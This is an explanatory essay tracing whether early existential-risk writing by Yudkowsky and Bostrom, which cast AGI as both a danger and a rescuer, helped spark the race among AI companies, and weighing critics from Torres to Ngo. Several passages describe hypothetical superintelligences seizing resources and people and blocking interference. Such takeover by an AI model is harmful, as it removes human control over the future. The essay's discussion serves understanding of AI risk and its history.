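# Did the idea of AI as humanity's rescuer fuel the race to build AGI?

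## What did early writers say about AI as both danger and protection?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies competing to build it. In 2023 their chief executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the companies continued working to build AGI afterward.

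In a small body of writing, mostly from between 2000 and 2014, people who studied how humanity might end described advanced AI as perhaps the worst danger ahead and also, if built well, the best protection against the other dangers. Critics have since charged that this pairing gave ambitious people a reason to build AGI before anyone else did. Judging that charge requires knowing what the early writers recommended. Their recommendations differed, and the two most important writers changed theirs over time.

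Much of the vocabulary comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds "in practically every field", from scientific creativity to social skills. AGI, by contrast, only matches people. Bostrom thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

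In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, a humanity that lives on safely but never develops much further has also suffered an existential disaster.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In the early texts it usually goes by the name "Friendly AI".

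The other central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI with no university training. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. DeepMind found its first funding among people connected to the institute. Bostrom worked at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005.

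Two overlapping movements carried their ideas to a wider public. The rationalists, who study probability theory and cognitive biases to reason better, gathered around the website LessWrong. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. The effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many chose to focus on AI. According to the anonymous chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, the ties between AI safety and effective altruism grew stronger in 2013.

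Promise and danger had already appeared together in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design still cleverer machines. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. What the later writers added was the thought that such a machine might save humanity from its other inventions. Their position, the danger-and-remedy framing, is really three claims:

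- **The power claim.** AGI is possible, and whoever or whatever controls it will decide the future.
- **The danger claim.** If its builders are careless, it will probably kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects.
- **The remedy claim.** If its builders do the job well, it will protect humanity against everything else, including AGI that other people build badly.

### Yudkowsky in a hurry, 1996 to 2001

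Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about smarter-than-human minds before he made the danger claim. As a teenager he read *True Names*, a novella by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who used the word "singularity" for the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future impossible to predict. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled that his second thought on reading one passage was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In *Sites* (1996), a message announcing his first web pages on the subject, he gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

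He argued that we should hurry to build a superintelligence whether or not objective moral value exists. If it does, he reasoned, a superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering it and would act on what it found. If it doesn't, a world in which the machine killed everybody would be no worse than the present one.

Bostrom saw the flaw in this early, in an email exchange with Yudkowsky in December 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) held that whatever the moral thing to do really is, the minds that come after the Singularity will be bound by the same reasoning. He granted that there would be a real problem if they weren't, but he saw no way to find out short of trying. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked.

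The fullest statement of the early position is *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which set out how to create a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself to become smarter. Yudkowsky proposed 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. These dates were his estimates of the "probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", not forecasts.

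The rival technology he had in mind was nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, some of which might copy themselves and serve as weapons. He considered it the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

The plan was practical about means. Yudkowsky wanted an open-source AI architecture, a commercial industry on top of it moving at the speed of the early web, money from Silicon Valley millionaires, and a nonprofit institute to hold the effort together. He also wanted supporters to stand ready to fight regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. (By the time the institute existed he had dropped the industry and the open-source method in favour of a private research team.)

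Yudkowsky saw AI as a remedy before he saw it as a danger. The plan's statement of goals presents AI only as the rescuer, and the threat is another technology. The document already describes a race, with a deadline and extinction as the result of losing, but the race is against that technology and not another AI laboratory. This matters for the later charge because it shows that someone could want to rush toward superintelligence for humanity's sake without first being afraid of it.

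Yudkowsky began to fear AI while he was working on its design. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical essay on how to produce a benevolent machine, which treats whether such a mind would help or harm the world as an open question. According to MIRI's account of its own history (2024), the founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. While looking into friendliness, Yudkowsky concluded that he had been "completely wrong" about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. He later analyzed the error in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997".

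The change was more gradual than that summary suggests. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The purpose thus included friendliness from the start, and still included creating the AI years after 2003. Well into the following decade, the institute's leaders expected that they, or a team very like them, would design and build a safe AI. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how hard this would be and what had to come first, but he had not yet concluded that nobody should do it.

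### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorted possible disasters into four groups. Under sudden extinction, it listed the causes roughly in order of likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. Bostrom's example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Superintelligence appeared twice more under disasters that humanity survives in a stunted form, once because the machine has faulty goals and once because a small group controls the first one and imposes its own values on everybody. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent.

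Near the end, he turned to AI as protection, under a principle he called differential technological development. It calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that we will have to face its dangers at some point whatever we do, but that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks".

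He gave two ways a superintelligence could help. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that it would shorten the dangerous period between someone being able to build destructive replicators and anyone having a defence against them. He argued that having nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was if it matters that we reach superintelligence by copying human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

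In this part of the paper, Bostrom wrote that there is a strong case for pursuing intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance "as vigorously as possible". The phrase is easy to misquote as a claim about superintelligence, but he said only that getting superintelligence early is desirable.

A few pages earlier, he was prepared to see a coalition of states use force against a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology, but he made no such proposal for AI.

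Bostrom was blunter a year later in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. He wrote that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to block anyone who tried to interfere. The outcome would therefore depend on the goals its designers gave it at the start. He then asked whether to delay or accelerate its development, and concluded that the way to minimise overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

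Bostrom's reasoning can be put into symbols, though he did not do so. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it arrives with no superintelligence to guard against it, and let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the threat from nanotechnology, so the chance of surviving both is 1 − *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive each in turn, so the chance is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). This is smaller than 1 − *s* as long as nanotechnology carries any risk and superintelligence is not certain to be fatal.

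This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that *s* stays the same whenever the machine arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* is 10 percent and *s* is 20 percent. Then waiting gives a 72 percent chance of survival, and going first gives 80 percent. But if haste makes the builders careless and *s* rises above 28 percent, going first becomes the worse choice. In Bostrom's sentence, only the words "with great care" support this assumption, and the words "as soon as possible" weaken it.

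The second assumption is that someone will eventually build superintelligence anyway. Bostrom said so, and called it a gamble we will probably have to take. Without this assumption, we could choose never to build superintelligence and face nanotechnology without it. In the example, that option gives 90 percent, the best of the three figures. It is less attractive than it looks, because under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, permanently giving up on advanced technology may count as a disaster too. Still, the advice to hurry depends on nobody being able to stop, and Bostrom gave that point only a few sentences in each paper.

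### The first mover, 2008

Yudkowsky had been worried about AI for several years when he wrote his best-known academic piece, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). It is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and a draft had circulated since 2006. Yudkowsky wrote in the draft that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Most of the chapter explains how people imagine an artificial mind as a kind of human, expect it to have human motives, and so underestimate how strange and powerful it could be.

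Yudkowsky's case for AI as protection rests on an argument about strategy. He distinguished plans that need everyone to cooperate, plans that need most people to, and "local" plans that a single group can carry out alone. He then imagined an easy case in which human institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give revocable power to the Friendly ones. Humanity could then choose its allies, and the Friendly AIs would help hold the unfriendly ones in check.

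In the harder case there is no time for any of that. A sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short while, by human standards, to get molecular nanotechnology or some equally fast means of acting on the world. The fate of life on Earth then depends mainly on what the first such mind is like, which Yudkowsky called the first-mover effect.

In 2003, Bostrom thought the risks that superintelligence would remove came mainly from other technologies. With a first-mover effect, a good AI also protects against bad AIs, but only if it is developed before them.

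Yudkowsky's advice in 2008, though, was very different from his advice in 1999. He set no target year. He wanted people to start work on the theory of Friendly AI long before anyone needed it, because he did not believe that a team could add friendliness to a finished design at the last minute. His argument supports both studying the problem and trying to get ahead of less careful builders.

By 2012, even people who disagreed about much else shared the view that AI could be both a danger and a protection. That January, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, held a long written debate with Ben Goertzel, the chairman of a company that was trying to build AGI. Muehlhauser opened the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) by listing what he thought they agreed on, before they went on to argue about rationality. He wrote that AGI was likely this century, that humans were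 unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, and that AGI was a potential existential risk which "if done wisely, could be the best thing that ever happens to us".

### *Superintelligence* and the order of arrival, 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a large public, mainly as a warning. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* summarizes the book's main thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. One supporting claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability does not determine its goals. Bostrom had made this point to Yudkowsky by email in 1998. Another is that the machine could take control of any resources on Earth, including people.

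The protective side still appears in a late chapter on strategy, where Bostrom discussed which technologies should arrive first. He repeated the principle of differential technological development and again described superintelligence as raising some existential risks while lowering others. It could nearly eliminate the threat from asteroids and natural pandemics and reduce accidents and conflicts involving new technologies. He still preferred it to come before advanced nanotechnology.

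But he now separated the question of order from the question of speed. Some dangers, which he called state risks, build up the longer humanity remains exposed, as the chance of an asteroid strike grows with every century spent unprotected. Others, which he called step risks, come from a single transition, and taking longer to reach it does not in itself make it more dangerous. State risks are a reason to hurry, but the arrival of superintelligence is largely a step risk, and extra time beforehand can help because people can use it to work on alignment. The 2003 argument had assumed that *s* stays fixed, a weakness Bostrom addressed in 2014. Instead of urging people to build superintelligence as soon as possible, he asked for work on the problem of control, collaboration between projects so that they would not race each other, and a commitment that whoever builds it does so for the benefit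 of all humanity.

Two reviewers at the time read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a warning. In a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with the work restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel was an AGI developer himself, so he had good reason to notice such a proposal. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) likewise presented the book as being about the risks that AI may pose to civilisation. Blaming the book for the race therefore requires explaining how other readers found encouragement in it. The papers of 2002 and 2003 are easier to blame because they do contain the advice, but far fewer people read them.

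### Believing in the danger without the remedy

The three claims are separable, though people often treat them as a package, and the remedy claim requires the most additional assumptions. Moving from "careless builders will kill us" to "careful builders will save us" requires believing that alignment is solvable, that careful builders can solve it before careless ones finish, and that the winner will then have enough power over everyone else's machines to keep them harmless. It also requires trusting the winner with that power. Bostrom's own list of disasters includes one in which the first superintelligence works exactly as intended, but the small group that controls it uses it to impose its own values on the world.

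Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an early writer who saw AI as powerful and dangerous but not as protection. He published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, a few months before Yudkowsky's institute opened. He thought intelligent machines were feasible within a few decades and might displace humanity. He knew of the proposal to build technological shields against technological threats, but expected the shields to be at least as dangerous as the threats. He advised giving up the research. Bostrom cited the article in 2002 but did not believe anyone could enforce a ban on the research.

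MIRI now holds a weaker version of the claim that AI could be a remedy. It wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and expects human extinction if the work goes on as it is. Yet it also says that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy", and that safe passage to a world with such systems would bring unprecedented prosperity. But it says nobody now alive knows how to build them well. One route its researchers have suggested is to improve human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On that view the remedy is real but a long way off, so it gives nobody a reason to start building now.

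## What is the charge, and who makes it?

Several people who warned that AGI might destroy humanity also founded, funded or worked for companies that are trying to build it. Critics say the warnings helped create those companies. Some say the people who gave the warnings started the AGI race, others say they sped it up, and others say only that they are now too close to the companies to oppose them.

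Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, makes the broadest version of the charge. In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres (2024) wrote that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than the people who fear it. Torres calls them "doomers", a name many of them find offensive, and says they have sped up the race more than the accelerationists, who openly want AGI as soon as possible.

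### Torres's argument in steps

Torres was writing for a magazine and did not number any premises. Set out in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. People who said that AGI could kill everyone helped to found the leading AGI companies, gave them early money, and went to work for them. (People and money.)
2. The same circle ran the conferences, mailing lists and websites where some future founders met like-minded people and investors. (People and money.)
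3. Their papers, books and blog posts made AGI a popular idea and got future founders interested in it. (Cause.)
4. Without one of those conferences, the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might never have started, or would have started later. (Cause.)
5. Many of these people thought that somebody would build AGI sooner or later, so it might as well be them. (Cause.)

Torres concludes that the doomers have done more to speed up AGI than the accelerationists have. Torres also finds it plausible that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

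The premises about people and money are the easiest to check, and Torres gives striking examples. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the rationalists and the effective altruists, has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Elon Musk signed an open letter in early 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

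But these premises could all be true even if none of the people involved made any difference. For example, an investor may fund a company that would have found the money elsewhere. The argument relies on the causal premises to show a difference, and the article supports those less well. The claim about the Singularity Summit concerns only DeepMind, and Torres hedges it by saying that the company might not have got going, "or at least not when it did". If DeepMind had started two years later, it would still have been in the race. To conclude that there would have been no race at all, Torres would have to show that nobody else would have started one, a question that has its own large literature.

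Torres's comparison of the doomers with the accelerationists doesn't help much either. Chipmakers, university researchers and the big technology companies are more obvious candidates for having done the most to speed up the race, and Torres doesn't compare the doomers with them.

Torres's case against the doomers also includes some things Yudkowsky did before he became one. For example, in 2001 he created SL4, a mailing list whose advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". That year, when he also published *Creating Friendly AI*, he was only beginning to doubt that a smarter machine would be kinder. If the list drew people towards AGI, it may have done so through his enthusiasm, which would tell us little about the effect of his later warnings.

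Some of the causal chains are long. Yudkowsky's posts convinced Tallinn that AGI was dangerous, and Tallinn helped Anthropic get started, so Torres argues that Yudkowsky helped speed up the race. Each step may be correct, but no one knows how much the posts contributed to Anthropic.

The article ends with the advice that governments should stop listening to them, because the doomers caused the problem. This doesn't follow from the rest of the article, since people who helped to cause a problem can still describe it correctly and may know more about it than most.

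### Altman's compliment

The best evidence that the early writing got founders interested is a tweet by Sam Altman, a founder and the chief executive of OpenAI. On 3 February 2023, he wrote that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly any respectable person would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduced the tweet.

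Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling when he complimented Yudkowsky, and the article *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) allows the same reading. Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created, so the compliment was unkind. The claims behind the joke could still be true. Altman is a good source on what interested him and why he and others started OpenAI, but a much weaker one on who did most for AGI in general.

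The remark is limited evidence, partly because Altman did not say which of Yudkowsky's ideas had the effect. He may have been moved by the thought that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful, by fear of it, or by the hope that careful builders could make it humanity's protector. He also thinks that building AGI is good on balance, which is why he could joke about a peace prize. So although he agrees with Torres about the cause, he doesn't agree that anyone should be sorry.

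### Complaints from inside

People in or near the rationalist and effective altruist movements made similar complaints years before Torres or Altman did. In December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander objected to its plan to share its research with everyone. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he granted that openness would stop anyone from monopolising AI if progress were slow and AI were easy to control. But he feared that if a system could quickly become superintelligent, openness would hand it to the most careless person in the world.

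Ben Hoffman made a more general complaint in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He told the story as a kind of parable in which some good people warned about superintelligent AI, other good people with a lot of money and no relevant expertise listened, and "the money was used to make the problem worse". Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had just made the largest grant in its history, to OpenAI. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board.

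Hoffman's argument covered two cases. In the first, the research at OpenAI and DeepMind really does lead towards superintelligence. DeepMind had been well ahead, so it could have slowed down and checked its work when things became dangerous. With a strong competitor, slowing down could mean losing the lead. If each team trusts itself more than the other, each has a reason to skip safety steps to get there first. Publishing the results also brings in more competitors, some of them less careful. In the second case, the research doesn't lead towards superintelligence. OpenAI then does none of this harm, but it draws money, talent and attention away from people working on alignment.

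Hoffman thought the research was more likely irrelevant to superintelligence. That now looks wrong, so his argument about competition is the one that matters. It assumes that DeepMind would have kept its lead and used it to proceed cautiously, which was never tested. Hoffman accepted the warnings but objected to how the people who heard them had spent their money.

Ben Landau-Taylor, by contrast, does blame the warnings. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argued that the movement inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is "achievable and supremely powerful". In the terms used earlier, he blames the power claim. To a software entrepreneur, the warning that AI could end the world also implies that AI is the most important thing anyone could work on.

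He adds that people saw this coming. He says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed that it was entirely plausible, but neither told him why the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and he was hardly neutral. But if it is accurate, the early campaigners can't say the risk never occurred to them. Landau-Taylor admits that he had imagined a contest with foreign governments, like the space race, but the race turned out to be a competition for profit among American companies.

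The person who shared Landau-Taylor's essay on LessWrong, under the title *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, disagreed strongly with many parts of it but could not easily recall a better critique by an outsider. A reader there pointed out that Landau-Taylor was not quite an outsider, because he had been around the wider rationalist community for some time. He does disagree with most of the movement on timing, since he sees no good reason to think that superintelligence is coming soon.

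The most detailed insider's version is by Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the previous decade, and that they helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". He uses the term "pessimization" for the general pattern in which people tend to produce the opposite of what they set out to achieve.

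Ngo says researchers came to justify a project by claiming that it would help alignment more than it would speed up AI. Such a claim depends on a guess about what would have happened without the project. Many guesses are possible, so a person who wants money, prestige or a feeling of impact can settle on a convenient one. Others in the field might have objected, but they were afraid to criticise the powerful and strongly inclined to assume good faith. In the end, he says, they accepted nearly any argument about consequences as a reason to build AI systems or ally with AI companies.

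One such argument concerns "overhangs", which are reserves of computing power or easy improvements that somebody could suddenly exploit. Some researchers said it was safer to use these up early so that progress would be slower later. Ngo replies that people used this reasoning to defend speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each assuming that some other ingredient would hold progress back. He makes a similar point about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, saying that this person was often another researcher who claimed to care about alignment and was using the same excuse.

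Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, and he thinks alignment researchers are more earnest about their impact than any other group of their size. But he concludes that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power. His targets also differ from Torres's. He mostly describes research inside the companies after about 2015, and he praises MIRI for keeping its own research private by default.

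A commenter on his post wrote that in early 2023 their research group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, kept quiet about them, and continued its theoretical work. The group then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. If that is typical, most of the people who held back are now little known, and a history that covers only the well-known figures will make the movement as a whole look more reckless than it was. The group's experience also suggests that ordinary incentives explain some of what Ngo attributes to bad reasoning.

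### Too close to the companies

The remaining critics focus more on what effective altruists have become than on who began the race. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, was an early one. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems", ironically in the name of safety. Her charge doesn't assume that AGI could kill everyone, or even that it is possible, because it would hold even if the race produced harmful products and never AGI.

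Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Both criticisms could be true even if effective altruists had nothing to do with starting the race.

Effective altruists have made the same charge among themselves. One commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged the movement to set aside its "all-too-close ties" to the industry. Another wrote that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race. But whether the community created the race depends on what would have happened without it, which is the counterfactual this commenter set aside.

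Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, belongs to neither movement. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether anyone can, but he thinks the obsession with it still does damage. He traces the idea of self-improving machines to futurists of the 1960s, well before Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

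### Which idea is to blame?

People often quote these critics together as if they agreed. The table gives a rough judgement of where each puts the blame or, in Altman's case, the credit.

| Critic | Talk of AGI as possible and powerful | The claim that AGI could rescue humanity | Investing in or working for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2017 | None | Some | Most |
| Gebru, 2022 | Little | Some | Most |
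| Altman, 2023 | Most | Not mentioned | Some |
| Torres, 2024 | Some | Little | Most |
| Landau-Taylor, 2025 | Most | Little | Much |
| Ngo, 2026 | Little | Some | Most |
| Williams, 2026 | None | None | Most |
| Newport | Most | None | Little |

The rescuer claim plays a surprisingly small part in Torres's article. It comes up only near the end, where Torres explains why people who feared AGI would build it, and even there the motive is a weaker one: "Someone will build it, so it might as well be us." A person could believe that and still wish that nobody would ever build AGI, because it requires only that we would do a less terrible job than the others. The rescuer claim is stronger, since it holds that AGI would also protect us from every other danger. Either belief can lead a worried person to found a company, but the critics mostly describe the weaker one, even though Bostrom's early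 papers argued for the rescuer claim.

Ngo comes closest to making the stronger charge. He describes two rival camps in alignment around the time of OpenAI's founding. One, at MIRI, wanted to understand intelligence deeply before building a safe AGI from scratch, while the other wanted to learn by scaling up language models. He points out that both camps planned to build AGI themselves. But most of his post is about research at the companies and the excuses people made for it.

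Each of the critics' complaints implies that the early writers should have done something different, so it matters which idea was at fault. If Landau-Taylor is right, they should have kept quiet, or at least kept AI's power out of the headlines. If the rescuer claim did the harm, they could have warned as loudly as they liked, as Bill Joy did in 2000, as long as they didn't promise a prize to whoever built AGI well. If the trouble was money and jobs, as Hoffman thought, they could have written the same things but refused to invest in the companies or work for them.

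The advice could also apply now. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's series, quotes his list of current strategies that he thinks are likely to repeat old mistakes. The list includes trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI, and trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. Landau-Taylor makes the same prediction about the government, which he expects to respond by funding military AI research.

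### The charge that the warnings are marketing

A different accusation, that warnings about AI are insincere, is easy to confuse with this one because it also links the warnings to AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of it. In one, companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, since a machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In another, they want to distract people from present harms. In the most popular, they hope governments will decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI, and ban the rest.

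Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) tells the story about regulation. It draws on Politico's reporting about a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington, and says the network wants AI policies that favour Silicon Valley. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) gives a milder version of the story about distraction. It argues that talk of AI as saviour and talk of AI as existential threat both draw attention away from who is responsible for the systems in use. This argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Torres also comes close to the cynical view, comparing the doomers to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain.

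Alexander thinks the three stories are clearly false and, as corporate plots, would be incredibly stupid. He points out that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. However, one of his independent experts, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at Google until 2023, so the two groups are less separate than Alexander suggests. Alexander also cites people who gave up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million.

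His most important argument is that the leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. He documents this for Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about strategy for dealing with superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same argument about dates to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because they go back decades.

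If Alexander is right, he has answered the cynics and made Torres's case stronger. Fears about AI could have led people to found the companies only if they were sincere and came first, rather than being invented later by a marketing department. That order doesn't prove the fears had this effect. Some of Torres's quotations are less useful for establishing the order. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after the company began, and Altman's gloomiest remarks are from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Legg's messages to Yudkowsky's mailing list are better evidence because they are much earlier.

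Anyone who makes both accusations against the same founder therefore has to say that the fear was real at first and became convenient later, which is quite possible. Krueger conceded that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but insisted that they are frightened of what they are building and would like someone to step in and stop the race.

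## How could a warning speed up the thing it warns of?

A founder who sincerely believes that AGI might kill everyone still needs some further reason to build it. There are at least five possible reasons, and they are worth considering separately because each would leave different evidence in letters, hiring and money. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, argues that ordinary failures explain most of what he calls pessimization, and that it is more useful to look for those failures.

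### Attention

The simplest possibility is that able people learned from the warnings that AGI was possible and would decide the future. Bostrom himself named this kind of risk in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One type is the idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, a well-prepared physicist who learns that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest.

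Another risk is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an already public idea causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of methods to search through, and a careful discussion of our worst weaknesses shortens that search. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that repeating a published idea can do no further harm.

AGI fits the second description better. Good had described a self-improving machine in print in 1965, and science fiction was full of clever computers. The early risk writers added emphasis, arguing that AGI matters more than anything else a talented person might work on. They may also have made the subject more respectable. Bostrom noted that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, and he worried that important work would go undone. But if that fear was also keeping ambitious people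 away from AGI, Bostrom was removing an obstacle by discussing it soberly as an Oxford philosopher.

Bostrom saw that the argument might apply to his own field, the study of existential risk. He wrote that this work could do more harm than good, though he added that "one likes to believe" it reduces risk on balance. He didn't recommend silence, partly because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make people curious about it.

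Evidence for this mechanism would be a founder or investor who first took AGI seriously because of these writings, changed plans soon afterwards, and was unlikely to have met the idea elsewhere. A letter from the time would be stronger evidence than an interview given twenty years later. Someone who was trying to build AGI before reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom would count against it. The mechanism depends only on the power claim, so it could work on a reader who skipped the parts about danger.

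Warnings about AI can make officials, as well as founders, more eager to have it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus complains that the rationalists expected powerful people to respond sensibly to careful arguments, but that their claims made AI more attractive to men like Pete Hegseth, who took charge of the US Defense Department in 2025.

### "Someone will build it, so it had better be us"

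Besides the two premises in its slogan, this argument assumes that our joining the race won't make the others go faster or be less careful. People seldom state this assumption.

The belief that someone will build AGI anyway can make itself true. If five groups each expect the other four to build AGI, all five may start building it, even if each would rather that nobody did. Each can then point to the others as proof that it was right. The academic forum article *Myth, Power, and Agency* describes something similar in military affairs, where talk of AI's inevitability becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

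The argument also discourages people from trying to slow AI down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons Scott Alexander had collected for disliking the idea. The first is that a safety movement would mostly slow the United States, so the outcome would depend on the competence of people elsewhere. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on how far behind the others are and whether they are following the United States.

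Private messages in which a founder treats AGI's arrival as inevitable, and regrets it, would be good evidence that the founder is building it only because others will. Later conduct would be better evidence. Someone with that motive should be keen to stop if the others agree to stop, and should put some effort into getting them to agree, so a founder who never tries probably had another motive.

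### Fear of a particular rival

Fearing one named competitor, as OpenAI's founders feared Google, is a different motive. It should rise and fall with news of the rival, and disappear if the rival gives up or turns out to be far behind. Evidence of it would be documents that name the rival and a change of pace when the news changes.

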